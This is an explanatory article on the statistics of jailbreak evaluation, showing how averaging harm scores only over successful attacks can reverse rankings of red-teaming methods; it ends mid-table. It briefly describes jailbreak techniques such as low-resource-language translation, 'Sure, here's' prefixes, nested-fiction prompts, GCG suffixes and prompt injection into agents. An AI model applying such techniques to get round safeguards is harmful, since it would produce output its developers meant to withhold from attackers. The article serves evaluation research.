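# Averaging harm scores over successful attacks only: how it biases comparisons between red-teaming methods

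## What a red-teaming comparison measures

Red teaming means attacking an AI system under controlled conditions to find out what harmful output an attacker could get from it. With language models, the attack is usually a jailbreak, which is a prompt, or a procedure for writing prompts, that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers compare jailbreaks mostly by how often each one works. Some also report how harmful the resulting answers were, and some of those average the harm scores over successful attacks only, which can make the weaker of two jailbreaks look more dangerous.

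### The parts of a comparison

A comparison starts with a fixed list of harmful requests, called queries, such as a request for a letter that defames someone to their employer. A method turns each query into one or more inputs for the target model, the model being tested. Some methods only append an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or translate the query into Zulu. Others run a long automated search for wording that works. The model's response then goes to a judge, which can be a person, a trained classifier, a second language model or a list of refusal phrases. The judge gives the response a yes-or-no success label and, in some studies, a harm score.

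A comparison of red-teaming methods has to use the same list of requests, target model and judge for every method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran eight methods on the same 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and repeated this for each of three openly available models.

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a given method, let S be 1 on a query if the judge labels the attack a success, and 0 if not. With n queries in the list,

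ASR = P(S=1) = (number of queries with S=1) / n

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, gives essentially this formula, but usage varies. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of the field, defines ASR as successful attacks divided by total attempts, which agrees with the formula only when every query gets a single attempt. The difference matters because some methods make more attempts per request than others. In their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested one method that drew up to 25 responses from the target model for each request and another that drew one. They counted requests rather than responses, so the denominator was 50 for both methods.

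The harm score, Y, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how harmful the response to a query is. For example, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) scores agents, which are models that can call tools such as web search and email, on malicious tasks. One task asks the agent to find a passport forger and order a fake passport, using simulated tools. A hand-written rubric checks whether the agent called the right tools, whether it called them in the right order, whether the email went to the right address and whether the email asked for the passport. An agent that passes only some of the checks gets partial credit. Judges in other studies mostly score from 0 to 5 or from 0 to 10, according to Lin and colleagues, and either scale can be converted to run from 0 to 1.

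A target model may give a harmful answer without any attack. Under one of the judges that Nguyen and colleagues used, Vicuna-7B gave a successful answer to 24% of the AdvBench requests in their original wording, and Llama 2-7B to none. A method tested on Vicuna should not get credit for those answers, so the harm difference, D, is the harm score under attack minus the harm score of the response to the unmodified query. D is negative when the response under attack is less harmful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports a similar result for a whole category, using shares of unsafe responses instead of graded scores. Before any attack, the share was 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content, and the share for sexual content fell to 17.67% under attack.

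That leaves the question of how to average. Conditional mean harm is the average over the method's successful queries:

E[Y | S=1] = (sum of Y over queries with S=1) / (number of queries with S=1)

All-query mean harm is the average over the whole list, failed attacks included:

E[Y] = (sum of Y over all queries) / n

Both formulas have a counterpart with D in place of Y. P and E are just shares and averages over the list. The second formula divides by the same number of queries for every method, whereas the first divides by a number that depends on how often the method succeeded.

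### How the two averages fit together

A simple identity links them:

E[Y] = P(S=1)·E[Y | S=1] + P(S=0)·E[Y | S=0]

The mean harm over all queries is the success rate times the mean harm of the successful attacks, plus the failure rate times the mean harm of the failed ones. The following invented example has one method and five queries, and the judge labels an attack a success if the response scores 0.5 or more.

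| Query | Harm with no attack | Harm under attack (Y) | Success (S) | Harm difference (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fake product review | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2. Defamatory letter | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3. Phishing email | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4. Malware | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5. Forged document | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The method succeeds on three of five queries, so P(S=1), the ASR, is 0.6 and the failure rate P(S=0) is 0.4. The successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so the conditional mean is 0.7. The failures average 0.1 rather than 0 because the model's response to query 4 contained some useful information, though it was not close to a success. The overall mean is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, which matches the mean of the third column. With harm differences, the sum is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.38.

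A reader cannot calculate the 0.46 from the 0.7 alone. If the method had succeeded only on query 2 and every other response had scored 0, the conditional mean would still be 0.7, but the all-query mean would be 0.14.

If failures score 0, the last term vanishes and all-query mean harm equals ASR times conditional mean harm. Real results sometimes come very close to this. Andriushchenko and colleagues split their runs by whether the agent refused, which is not quite the same as splitting by success, but the identity holds for any yes-or-no split. With a jailbreak template, GPT-4o refused 13.6% of the tasks and had an average harm score of 84.2% on the rest. Multiplying 0.864 by 84.2% gives 72.7%, which matches the harm score they report over all tasks.

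The failure term is sometimes larger. When forced to call a tool, an option that many providers offer, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.5% of the tasks and had an average harm score of 84.0% on the others. If the refused runs had all scored zero, the average over all tasks would be about 13%, but the reported figure is 29.5%. The other 16 points or so must come from runs that the judge labelled refusals, which must have averaged nearly 20%. These runs can score above zero because the refusal judge read every message in a run, and an agent sometimes refuses after it has already carried out several steps of the task. An average that excludes refused runs leaves out that harm.

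### Why researchers want a severity figure

Harm scores are useful even though attack success rate (ASR) is much simpler, because ASR gives every success the same weight. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a response counts as a success under one judge when its score exceeds 0.5, so ASR counts a middling answer scored at 0.625 the same as a full set of convincing instructions scored at 1.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) gives a starker pair of cases, each of which counts as one success. Both are prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or email that an agent will read. In one, the agent saves the attacker's note to a file that only the agent can read. In the other, the agent shares a sensitive document with an outsider, who then has ongoing access to it.

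Owiredu-Ashley graded such episodes on seven levels, from no harmful effect to a chain of escalating actions, and found that ASR fell but severity rose under a defence that marks off untrusted text with delimiters. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, ASR fell from 48% to 40%, while the number of episodes in the top two levels rose from one to three. Two extra episodes are too few to rank defences on. But the counts cover all episodes, successful or not, so a shrinking denominator cannot explain the rise. An average severity over successes alone could have risen just because the defence blocked some of the milder attacks.

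Graded ratings date back to at least 2022, when *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reported 38,961 attacks written by people, who rated their own success from 0 to 4. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) objected in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that most work still used a yes-or-no label and ignored how useful the answer was to an attacker. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gives another reason for scoring harm, taken from Andriushchenko and colleagues. Some attacks stop a model from refusing but leave it too impaired to do the task, and a refusal count alone would rate these as highly as attacks that work.

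### What published studies report

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and recorded which metrics each one used. ASR appears in 66 of them (86.8%) and harm scores in 21 (27.6%). Other metrics are rarer, with six papers reporting the average number of attempts and four the refusal rate. Since 66 and 21 add up to 87, at least 11 of the 76 papers report both ASR and harm scores.

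These counts come from a search that Wan and colleagues ran in June 2025. It covered the main conferences and publication archives for language processing, human-computer interaction and AI, so it may have missed preprints, industry reports and jailbreak papers that do not call their work red teaming. Wan and colleagues also did not record whether the 21 papers averaged harm over all queries or over successes only, so there is no good estimate of how common the conditional average is.

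*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), on training agents to refuse harmful tool use, reports both a harm score over all harmful tasks and a "Non-Refusal Harm Score" over only the runs without a refusal, which it describes as safety conditional on acting. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) also reports both kinds of score, and the comparison is useful there. On harmless tasks, it takes the gap between the full score and the non-refusal score as a sign that much of the lost performance came from agents refusing rather than trying and failing.

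Conditional figures can rest on very little data. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents' decisions about tool use, reports a 100% harm rate for Mistral-7B among the harmful requests on which it made a tool call. It also reports that there were 23 such calls and that the 95% confidence interval extends down to 85.7%. Without the count and the interval, a reader would see the worst possible harm rate but not how uncertain it is.

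A confidence interval reflects a small sample, but it would not reveal another problem, which appears in the results that Andriushchenko and colleagues report for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without an attack, the model refused 85.2% of the 264 tasks in the public test set and had an average harm score of 91.0% on the remaining 39 or so. With the jailbreak template, it refused 16.7% and averaged 81.9% on the remaining 220. The average over non-refused tasks therefore makes jailbreaking look less harmful than asking plainly. It cannot be a correct measure of the attack's effect, because the jailbreak raised the average harm score over all tasks from 13.5% to 68.7%. Andriushchenko and colleagues report the refusal rate and both averages side by side, and they don't use the non-refused average to judge the attack. They use it to check that a jailbroken agent is about as competent as the same agent on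 harmless tasks, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 82.0%.

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, including the population it refers to. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that red-teaming comparisons often go wrong because their estimands are not comparable. If one method has an ASR of 0.65 and another 0.40, the first had a higher rate of success labels in that experiment, but calling it superior requires two estimands that are worth comparing. Their parallel is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a comparison that no amount of data would make valid.

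A conditional mean estimates a method's expected harm on the queries where that method succeeds. Another method will succeed on a different set of queries, which may overlap with the first a great deal or hardly at all. A gap between two methods' conditional means can therefore come from differences in harm on the same queries, from differences in which queries are included in each average, or from both.

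## How averaging over successes can reverse a ranking

One method can get a more harmful response than another on every query in a list and still have the lower conditional mean. This happens when the stronger method also succeeds on hard queries but gets milder answers there, which pull its average down. The weaker method fails on those queries, and its average stays high because a conditional mean excludes failures.

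### A worked example

Suppose a list has 100 queries, 60 of them easy and 40 hard. Method A succeeds on every easy query, with a harm score of 0.80 each time, and fails on every hard one. Method B succeeds on all 100, with a harm score of 0.85 on the easy queries and 0.50 on the hard ones. Failed attacks score 0.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on each of the 60 easy queries | 0.80 | 0.85 |
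| Harm on each of the 40 hard queries | 0 (all fail) | 0.50 |
| ASR | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Conditional mean harm | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| All-query mean harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |

B's conditional mean is (60 × 0.85 + 40 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.71, and its all-query mean is the same because it has no failures. A's successes all score 0.80, so its conditional mean is 0.80, and its all-query mean is (60 × 0.80 + 40 × 0) / 100 = 0.48.

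B is ahead of A by 0.05 on each easy query and by 0.50 on each hard one. But A is ahead by 0.09 on conditional mean harm, so ranking the methods by that figure would make A, the weaker method, look more dangerous.

If failed attacks score 0, mean harm over all queries equals ASR times conditional mean harm, so readers can detect a reversal like this from published figures. B has the higher mean over all queries if the ratio of its ASR to A's is greater than the ratio of A's conditional mean to B's. B's ASR is 1.00 / 0.60 = 1.67 times A's, while A's conditional mean is only 0.80 / 0.71 = 1.13 times B's. The AgentHarm results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also meet this condition by a wide margin, since the jailbreak multiplied the share of non-refused tasks by 5.6 and lowered the average score on those tasks by only a tenth.

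### Splitting the gap

The gap between the conditional means, B minus A, is −0.09. Both methods succeed on the 60 easy queries, where B averages 0.85 and A averages 0.80, a gap of +0.05. The remaining −0.14 is the composition effect. B also succeeds on 40 hard queries, and including them lowers its average from 0.85 to 0.71.

0.71 − 0.80 = (0.85 − 0.80) + (0.71 − 0.85) = 0.05 − 0.14 = −0.09

Only the 0.05 compares the two methods. The −0.14 compares B with itself on two different sets of queries.

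Economists have the same problem with earnings, which are zero for people without a job. In *Logs with zeros?*, Chen and Roth (2022) derive the split for the case where everyone who would work without a training programme would also work with it, just as B succeeds wherever A does. The composition effect is then the share of B's successes that A misses, multiplied by B's average harm on those queries minus its average harm on the queries where both succeed. In the example, that is 0.4 × (0.50 − 0.85) = −0.14. Chen and Roth expect this term to be negative in many economic settings, because people who find work only because of a programme probably earn less than people who would have found work anyway.

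Two real methods will usually overlap only in part, with each succeeding on some queries where the other fails. Let b be the share of B's successes on which A fails, and a the share of A's successes on which B fails. Each conditional mean is a weighted average of the common successes and the method's own extra successes, so subtracting one from the other gives

E[Y_B | S_B=1] − E[Y_A | S_A=1]
= E[Y_B − Y_A | both succeed]
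+ b · (E[Y_B | only B succeeds] − E[Y_B | both succeed])
− a · (E[Y_A | only A succeeds] − E[Y_A | both succeed])

The first term on the right is the gap on common successes, and the other two together are the composition effect. If a method has no extra successes, its term is zero. Chen and Roth credit the economist Joshua Angrist with a similar decomposition from 2001, which also allows for partial overlap.

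Composition effects can occur even when two methods have equal success rates. Two more invented methods, X and Z, each succeed on 50 of 100 queries, including 40 on which both succeed. Both average 0.70 on those 40. X averages 0.90 on its other 10 successes, and Z averages 0.40 on its other 10. The conditional means are therefore 0.74 for X and 0.64 for Z. With Z in the place of B, the formula gives 0 + 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.70) − 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.70) = −0.10, so the whole gap is a composition effect. If failures score 0, X is also ahead over the full list, by 0.37 to 0.32, but it is no more harmful than Z on the queries where both succeed.

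The gap can also be split another way. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (Lee and Liu, 2025) describes a version that uses one method's successes throughout. Over B's successes, which are all 100 queries, B averages 0.71 and A averages 0.48, a difference of +0.23 between the methods. The other −0.32 comes from the rise in A's average from 0.48 over all 100 queries to 0.80 over its own 60 successes. B is ahead in both splits, but the other split's 0.05 measures the difference in severity where both methods work, while the 0.23 also counts A's failures as harmless.

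Lee and Liu can't calculate their version in a study of wages, because nobody observes what an unemployed person would have earned. Researchers who run every method on every query can calculate both if they keep the score for each query. Readers who have only the averages and success rates can't, but they can sometimes bound the gap for common successes.

### How far selection moves one average

The 0.32 is the distance between A's conditional mean and its own all-query mean. A short identity gives this distance for any method:

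E[Y | S=1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, S) / P(S=1)

Cov(Y, S) is the covariance of harm and success, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if harm tends to be higher on successful queries and negative if harm tends to be lower on them.

The identity follows from multiplying Y by S, which leaves the harm score unchanged on a success and makes it 0 on a failure. Therefore E[YS] = P(S=1) · E[Y | S=1], and dividing by P(S=1) gives E[Y | S=1] = E[YS] / P(S=1). Since E[S] = P(S=1), subtracting E[Y] from both sides gives E[Y | S=1] − E[Y] = (E[YS] − E[Y]·E[S]) / P(S=1), where the numerator is the covariance of Y and S.

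For A, E[YS] is 0.48 and E[Y]·E[S] is 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.288, so the covariance is 0.192. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 0.32, which matches the difference between A's two averages, 0.80 − 0.48. For B, S is always 1, so the covariance is 0 and the two averages are equal.

In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) derive this identity for studies of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Some of these studies score only the questions that the model answered correctly. They note that the identity is algebraic and needs no assumption about causes. Biologists use a closely related identity. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains that the covariance between a trait and fitness describes the part of evolutionary change due to natural selection. The average of a trait can rise because individuals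 with more of it leave more offspring, without any individual changing. Likewise, A's average rises from 0.48 to 0.80 because 40 queries drop out, without any response changing.

When failures score 0, the difference between the two averages is the failure rate times the conditional mean, which for A is 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32. Any method that sometimes fails will therefore have a positive covariance, so a positive covariance is weak evidence that a method succeeds on a special kind of query.

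Suppose a method R succeeds on a random 60% of the list, made up of 36 easy queries and 24 hard ones, with a harm score of 0.80 on each. R has the same ASR as A, the same two averages and the same covariance of 0.192, but its successes have the same mix of easy and hard queries as the full list. B averages 0.71 on those 60 queries, so R's lead over B of 0.09 is a real difference in severity and the composition effect is zero. A's lead over B comes entirely from composition, yet the published averages and success rates would be identical for A and R.

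Someone who knows which queries are hard can tell A and R apart. Pan and Pan split the covariance into a part between groups of queries and a part within them. For A, the whole 0.192 comes from the difference between the easy and hard groups, because A either always succeeds or always fails within each group. For R, all of it comes from variation within the groups.

The identity also applies to B's harm scores combined with A's success labels. B averages 0.85 where A succeeds and 0.71 over the whole list, a difference of 0.14. The covariance is 0.51 − 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.084, and 0.084 / 0.6 is again 0.14. This is the size of the composition effect. Here the covariance is informative, because B has a real score on every query that A fails. With R's success labels, the covariance would be zero.

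### A better attack can lower the average

Suppose A's developers improve it so that it also succeeds on 10 of the hard queries, with a harm score of 0.50, and nothing else changes. Its conditional mean falls to (60 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.50) / 70 = 0.76, while its all-query mean rises from 0.48 to 0.53. Further improvements of the same kind lower the conditional mean more.

| Hard queries on which A succeeds | ASR | Conditional mean harm | All-query mean harm |
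|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The final version of A is at least as harmful as the original on every query, yet it has the lowest conditional mean in the table. In general, an extra success lowers the conditional mean if its harm score is below the current mean, and it raises the all-query mean if it scores higher than the failed response it replaces.

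A method can also improve its ranking by failing more often. If B stopped succeeding on the 40 hard queries, its conditional mean would rise from 0.71 to 0.85 and it would overtake A, while its all-query mean would fall from 0.71 to 0.51. Tuning an attack to maximise conditional mean harm could therefore produce one that works only on a few queries with very harmful answers.

The same jump can happen without any change to the attack. Suppose the judge counts a response as a success if it scores at least 0.5, and the researchers raise the cut-off to 0.6. B's answers to the hard queries now count as failures, so its conditional mean again goes from 0.71 to 0.85. Its all-query mean stays at 0.71 as long as the researchers keep the original scores for failed attacks instead of setting them to 0. Cut-offs vary in practice. Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on identical model outputs and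 found that the choice of evaluator and cut-off can change ASR and, in one comparison, which model looks more robust.

### Why identical queries are not enough

Both methods faced the same 100 queries, but discarding failures makes the comparison unfair because each method's own successes determine which queries count toward its average. A's average then covers 60 easy queries, while B's covers those 60 plus 40 hard ones.

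Medical researchers have this problem when patients die before a trial ends. Suppose the outcome is quality of life a year after treatment begins. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, but researchers can measure quality of life only in survivors. Zehavi and Nevo (2021), in *A matching framework for truncation by death problems*, explain that some of the treated survivors might have died without the treatment, so the two groups of survivors are no longer comparable. A drug that kept the frailest patients alive could lower survivors' average quality of life without making anyone worse off.

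This is a kind of survivorship bias, the error of treating the cases that passed a filter as if they represented all the cases that entered it. In the example, B's average is lower because it includes the hard queries on which B succeeded, whereas a method that failed on those queries would have excluded them from its average.

Zehavi and Nevo also discuss the obvious remedy of giving patients who died a score of 0. The resulting treatment effect is well defined, but it mixes the effect on survival with the effect on quality of life. All-query mean harm has the same drawback. B's lead of 0.23 combines 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 from more harmful answers to the easy queries and 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 from succeeding on the hard ones.

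In red teaming, a researcher can run both A and B on every query and see where both succeed. This isn't possible in a clinical trial, because each patient gets either the treatment or the control, so nobody can tell which patients would have survived under both.

Statisticians often call the general problem collider bias. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* defines a collider as a variable that two other variables influence. Looking only at cases with a particular value of the collider can make those two variables seem related when they are not. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two independent coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. If the bell has rung and the first coin shows tails, the second must show heads. If the first shows heads, the second is still equally likely to be heads or tails. The two results are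 therefore negatively correlated among the tosses that ring the bell.

In red teaming, success is the bell, and the two causes are the strength of the method and the ease of the query. Over the full list these are unrelated, because every method gets the same queries. Among the successes they are related. If A succeeded, the query must have been easy, whereas B's success gives no information about the query. Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, use diagrams of arrows to trace such problems, and the diagram for this one is short:

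method → success ← difficulty → harm

There is normally no route from method to harm through difficulty, because the method doesn't affect how hard a query is. Keeping only the successes opens one. The methods' successes then differ in difficulty, and since difficulty affects harm, they differ in harm too. (The method also has its own direct effect on harm, which is what a comparison is supposed to measure.)

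How much this matters depends on how strongly each cause affects selection. Munafò and colleagues simulated a population of 9 million people in which a genetic score had no relation to an outcome, then tested for a relation among the about 500,000 people who took part in a study. Both the outcome and a trait linked to the score affected who took part. When those effects were weak, 89 to 97 of every 100 simulated studies gave a 95% confidence interval that correctly included zero. When the effects were stronger and the genetic score was closely linked to the trait, none did.

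They also found a possible case in real data. In a British study of families, a genetic score for smoking had almost no relation to whether mothers had a degree (an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no relation). In a smaller group that researchers had selected because DNA samples were available, the ratio was 1.20. The analysis of that group included only 791 people and the confidence interval reached down to 1.02, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

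Judge errors can add to the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a judge's error rates can differ between jailbreaks. For example, attacks that append strings of meaningless characters may produce more responses that a judge wrongly labels as successes. If those responses get low harm scores, they raise the method's ASR and lower its conditional mean, even if its genuine successes come on the same queries as its rival's.

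### When the comparison is safe

Comparing conditional means is harmless if the composition effect is zero or too small to matter. It is zero, for example, when both methods succeed on the same queries. The shares a and b are then zero, and the gap is the difference in harm on those queries. The gap doesn't cover the queries on which both methods fail, but it is a fair comparison on the rest. Whether the methods succeed on the same queries can't be established from the ASRs alone, as X and Z show.

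The comparison is also safe if success is unrelated to severity, meaning the harm that an attack causes when it works. If B scored 0.85 on the hard queries as well, its conditional mean would be 0.85 and the gap would be the correct +0.05, despite the 40 extra successes. Lee and Liu describe two common assumptions in studies like theirs, identical selection and selection unrelated to the outcome, and warn that both can be unrealistic. The second is hard to believe for a list that runs from fake product reviews to malware, because a request's topic can affect both how firmly a model refuses it and how harmful an answer would be.

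A third case is when both methods succeed on nearly everything. If each has an ASR of at least 95%, each fails on at most 5 queries in 100, so the other can be the only one to succeed on at most 5. Neither a nor b can therefore exceed 5/95, or about 5%. If successes score between 0.5 and 1, each term of the composition effect is at most 0.026, and their sum is at most 0.053. Composition alone could not explain a gap of 0.09, though it could explain a gap of 0.03. This limit holds only if both success rates are high. In the main example, B succeeds on 100% of queries, but the comparison still fails because A succeeds on only 60%.

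Outside these cases, the bias can run in either direction. The table below keeps A as it was and changes only B's harm scores.

| B's harm, easy | B's harm, hard | B's conditional mean | Gap to A | On common successes | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
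| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.08 |

In the third row, the conditional means correctly put B ahead, but by nearly twice its lead on the queries where both methods succeed. In the last row, B has the higher conditional mean even though its answers are less harmful than A's on every query where both succeed.

Pan and Pan give a hypothetical example in which looking only at correct answers biases the estimates for two models in opposite directions. The estimated share of cases in which reasoning determines the answer rises from 45% to 50.4% for one model and falls from 70% to 30.8% for the other, so the ranking reverses. The example relies on strong assumptions, including that the models can sometimes reach answers by a shortcut, and Pan and Pan did not detect such shortcuts in their main tests of real models. Still, it shows that always correcting in the same direction would not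 work. In *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables*, Nguyen (2016) derives conditions that determine the direction of the bias when the variables have only two values, but harm scores usually have more.

In red teaming, a stronger method's extra successes could plausibly be either less or more harmful than its other successes. A target model may give vague or incomplete answers to the requests its developers trained it hardest to refuse, which would make the extra successes mild, as in the main example. But full answers to those requests may also do the most damage, and a judge that takes this into account would score them higher. Researchers can check which applies to their own data by splitting the stronger method's successes into queries where the weaker method also succeeds and queries where it fails, then comparing the average harm scores. For B, these averages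 are 0.85 and 0.50.

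## Which attempts enter the average

The mean harm score over successful attacks depends on which queries count as successes. That depends partly on the strength of the attack, but also on the researchers' choice of judge, cut-off for success, number of attempts per query and way of scoring a query that drew several responses. Some researchers also first remove the queries that the target model answers without an attack. Two studies can therefore run the same attack on the same model and average over different queries.

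### The cut-off

Suppose a judge gives five responses harm scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and a response counts as a success if its score reaches the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Successes | ASR | Conditional mean harm | All-query mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 halves the attack success rate and increases the average harm score of successful attacks by a third, while the average over all queries stays the same.

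How much the cut-off for success matters depends on how a judge spreads its scores. Wan and colleagues tried different cut-offs on 1,040 responses to GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of characters to add to a request. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5 and gave 48 successes (4.6%) with a cut-off of 3. Counting only the top score as a success, as some papers do, left about 14 (1.3%). A second judge used a scale from 0 to 10 and put most responses near one end or the other, so its attack success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whatever the cut-off.

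If only the top score of 5 counts as a success, the conditional mean is uninformative because it equals 5 for every method with at least one success.

### One judge or two

In the five-response example, a response counts as a success if its harm score reaches the cut-off, so the conditional mean can't be lower than either the cut-off or the all-query mean. Neither limit holds if one judge labels the successes and another scores the harm, because the second judge may give a 0 to a response that the first labeled a success.

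Wan and colleagues found an extreme case when they ran ToxiGuardrail, a classifier that detects toxic language, on the 1,040 GCG responses. It flagged 3, none of which were among the 48 that a human annotator had labelled successful, so they left the classifier out of their main comparison. Most of the successful responses gave harmful instructions in ordinary, polite wording. If a study used the human labels to define success and ToxiGuardrail's verdicts as harm scores (1 if flagged, 0 if not), mean harm would be 0.003 over all the responses and exactly 0 over the successes.

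Nguyen and colleagues found that the two designs can give very different success rates for the same attack. The attack translates a request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the responses back into English. One judge, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It counted 144 successes in 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models), or 96.0%. Another judge, the language model Qwen3-30B with published scoring instructions, counted 4, or 2.7%. The attack ranked first of eight under keyword matching and last under Qwen3. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English without answering it.

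Qwen3's harm scores for this attack add up to about 2.75 over the 150 cases. If keyword matching defines success, the conditional mean is at most 2.75 / 144, or 0.02. If Qwen3's labels define success, it could be as high as 2.75 / 4, or 0.69. These figures are approximate. The published scale has steps of 0.125, so three successes on Vicuna, each scoring above 0.5, should total at least 1.875. The reported mean implies a total of 1.75. Nguyen and colleagues say their scoring code still needs checking.

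Qwen3 is not the strictest judge for every attack. A third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, counted 94 successes for the translation attack but none for DeepInception, which wraps the request in a nested science-fiction story. Qwen3 counted 56 successes for DeepInception. A method with no successes has no conditional mean, so under the classifier DeepInception would drop out of a severity comparison.

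### Which successes a judge misses

Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to the GCG responses. The judges unanimously rejected 918, unanimously accepted 10, and disagreed on the other 112. The disputed responses include 39 of the 48 that the human annotator labelled successful, so whether a genuine success enters the average depends mostly on the choice of judge.

The misses also cluster by topic. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3, 14 of them responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no category for misinformation, missed 35 of the 48 successes, including 23 that involved misinformation. Averaging only the successes either judge detected would leave out much of the misinformation, which would raise the average if those answers tend to be milder than instructions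 for hacking.

The moderation tool also flagged 45 responses that the annotator did not count as successes, so only 13 of its 58 successes were genuine by the human labels. At least 32 of the 58 contained a standard refusal phrase, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or weapons. The labels come from one person, the study's first author. Another annotator might have labeled some responses differently, but is very unlikely to have counted the refusals as successes.

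*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes the broader claim that automated judges do little better than chance on jailbreak outputs. The claim is based on human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five attacks, counting plain requests as one attack. The study lists overall accuracy for three judges, which ranged from 51% to 59% on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

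To save effort, however, the researchers asked people to label only responses that another automated judge had scored above 0.5. This filter removed the plain refusals, which make up most of the output and which judges usually get right, as the 918 unanimous rejections suggest. "Coin flip" is therefore too harsh a description of judges in general, but it may be a fair description of how they perform on responses that some judge has flagged, which are the only ones an average over successes includes.

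*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives inconsistent figures for how many of the flagged responses were actually harmful. It counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but reports these as 78% and 22%, when the counts give the reverse. If the counts are right, about 22% of the flagged responses were harmful.

False positives would matter less if they affected every method equally. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which they don't. Two target models have the same true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the expected ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46. The expected ASR is

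TPR × (true success rate) + FPR × (1 − true success rate)

where TPR is the share of genuine successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The two ASRs require a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the first model, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second.

The same thing can happen with two methods on one model. Suppose half of each method's attempts genuinely succeed, and that these score 0.8 for harm while everything else scores 0. Both methods then have an all-query mean of 0.40. Out of 100 attempts with the first method, the judge marks 60 as successful, and 45 of those are genuine, so the conditional mean is 45 × 0.8 / 60 = 0.60. With the second method, the judge marks 46 as successful, and 38 of those are genuine, so the conditional mean is 38 × 0.8 / 46 = 0.66. The first method looks more successful and less severe, although the two are equally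 good. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and each method, which would reveal that the judge's accuracy differs between the two.

### The number of attempts

If each attempt at a query succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, this chance is 1% with one attempt and 98% with 392.

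The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that samples responses under many generation settings, and reported an ASR of 0.89 for it on Llama 2 13B, against 0.31 for GCG. Their attack drew 392 responses for each request and submitted the highest-scoring one to the judge, while GCG got a single response.

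Chouldechova and colleagues ask for both accurate measurement and comparable estimands. A best-of-392 rate and a single-response rate are not comparable, even with a perfect judge. For a fairer test, they suggest trying 392 of the 500 versions of the added string that GCG's search goes through, and counting a request as a success if any of them works.

Conditional means have the same problem, but extra attempts can lower them instead of raising them. Suppose 50 of 100 queries are easy, with a 50% chance of success per attempt and a harm score of 0.8 for each success. The other 50 are hard, with a 1% chance of success per attempt and a harm score of 0.4 for each success. Failures score 0.

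| Attempts per query | Expected successes, easy | Expected successes, hard | Conditional mean harm | All-query mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
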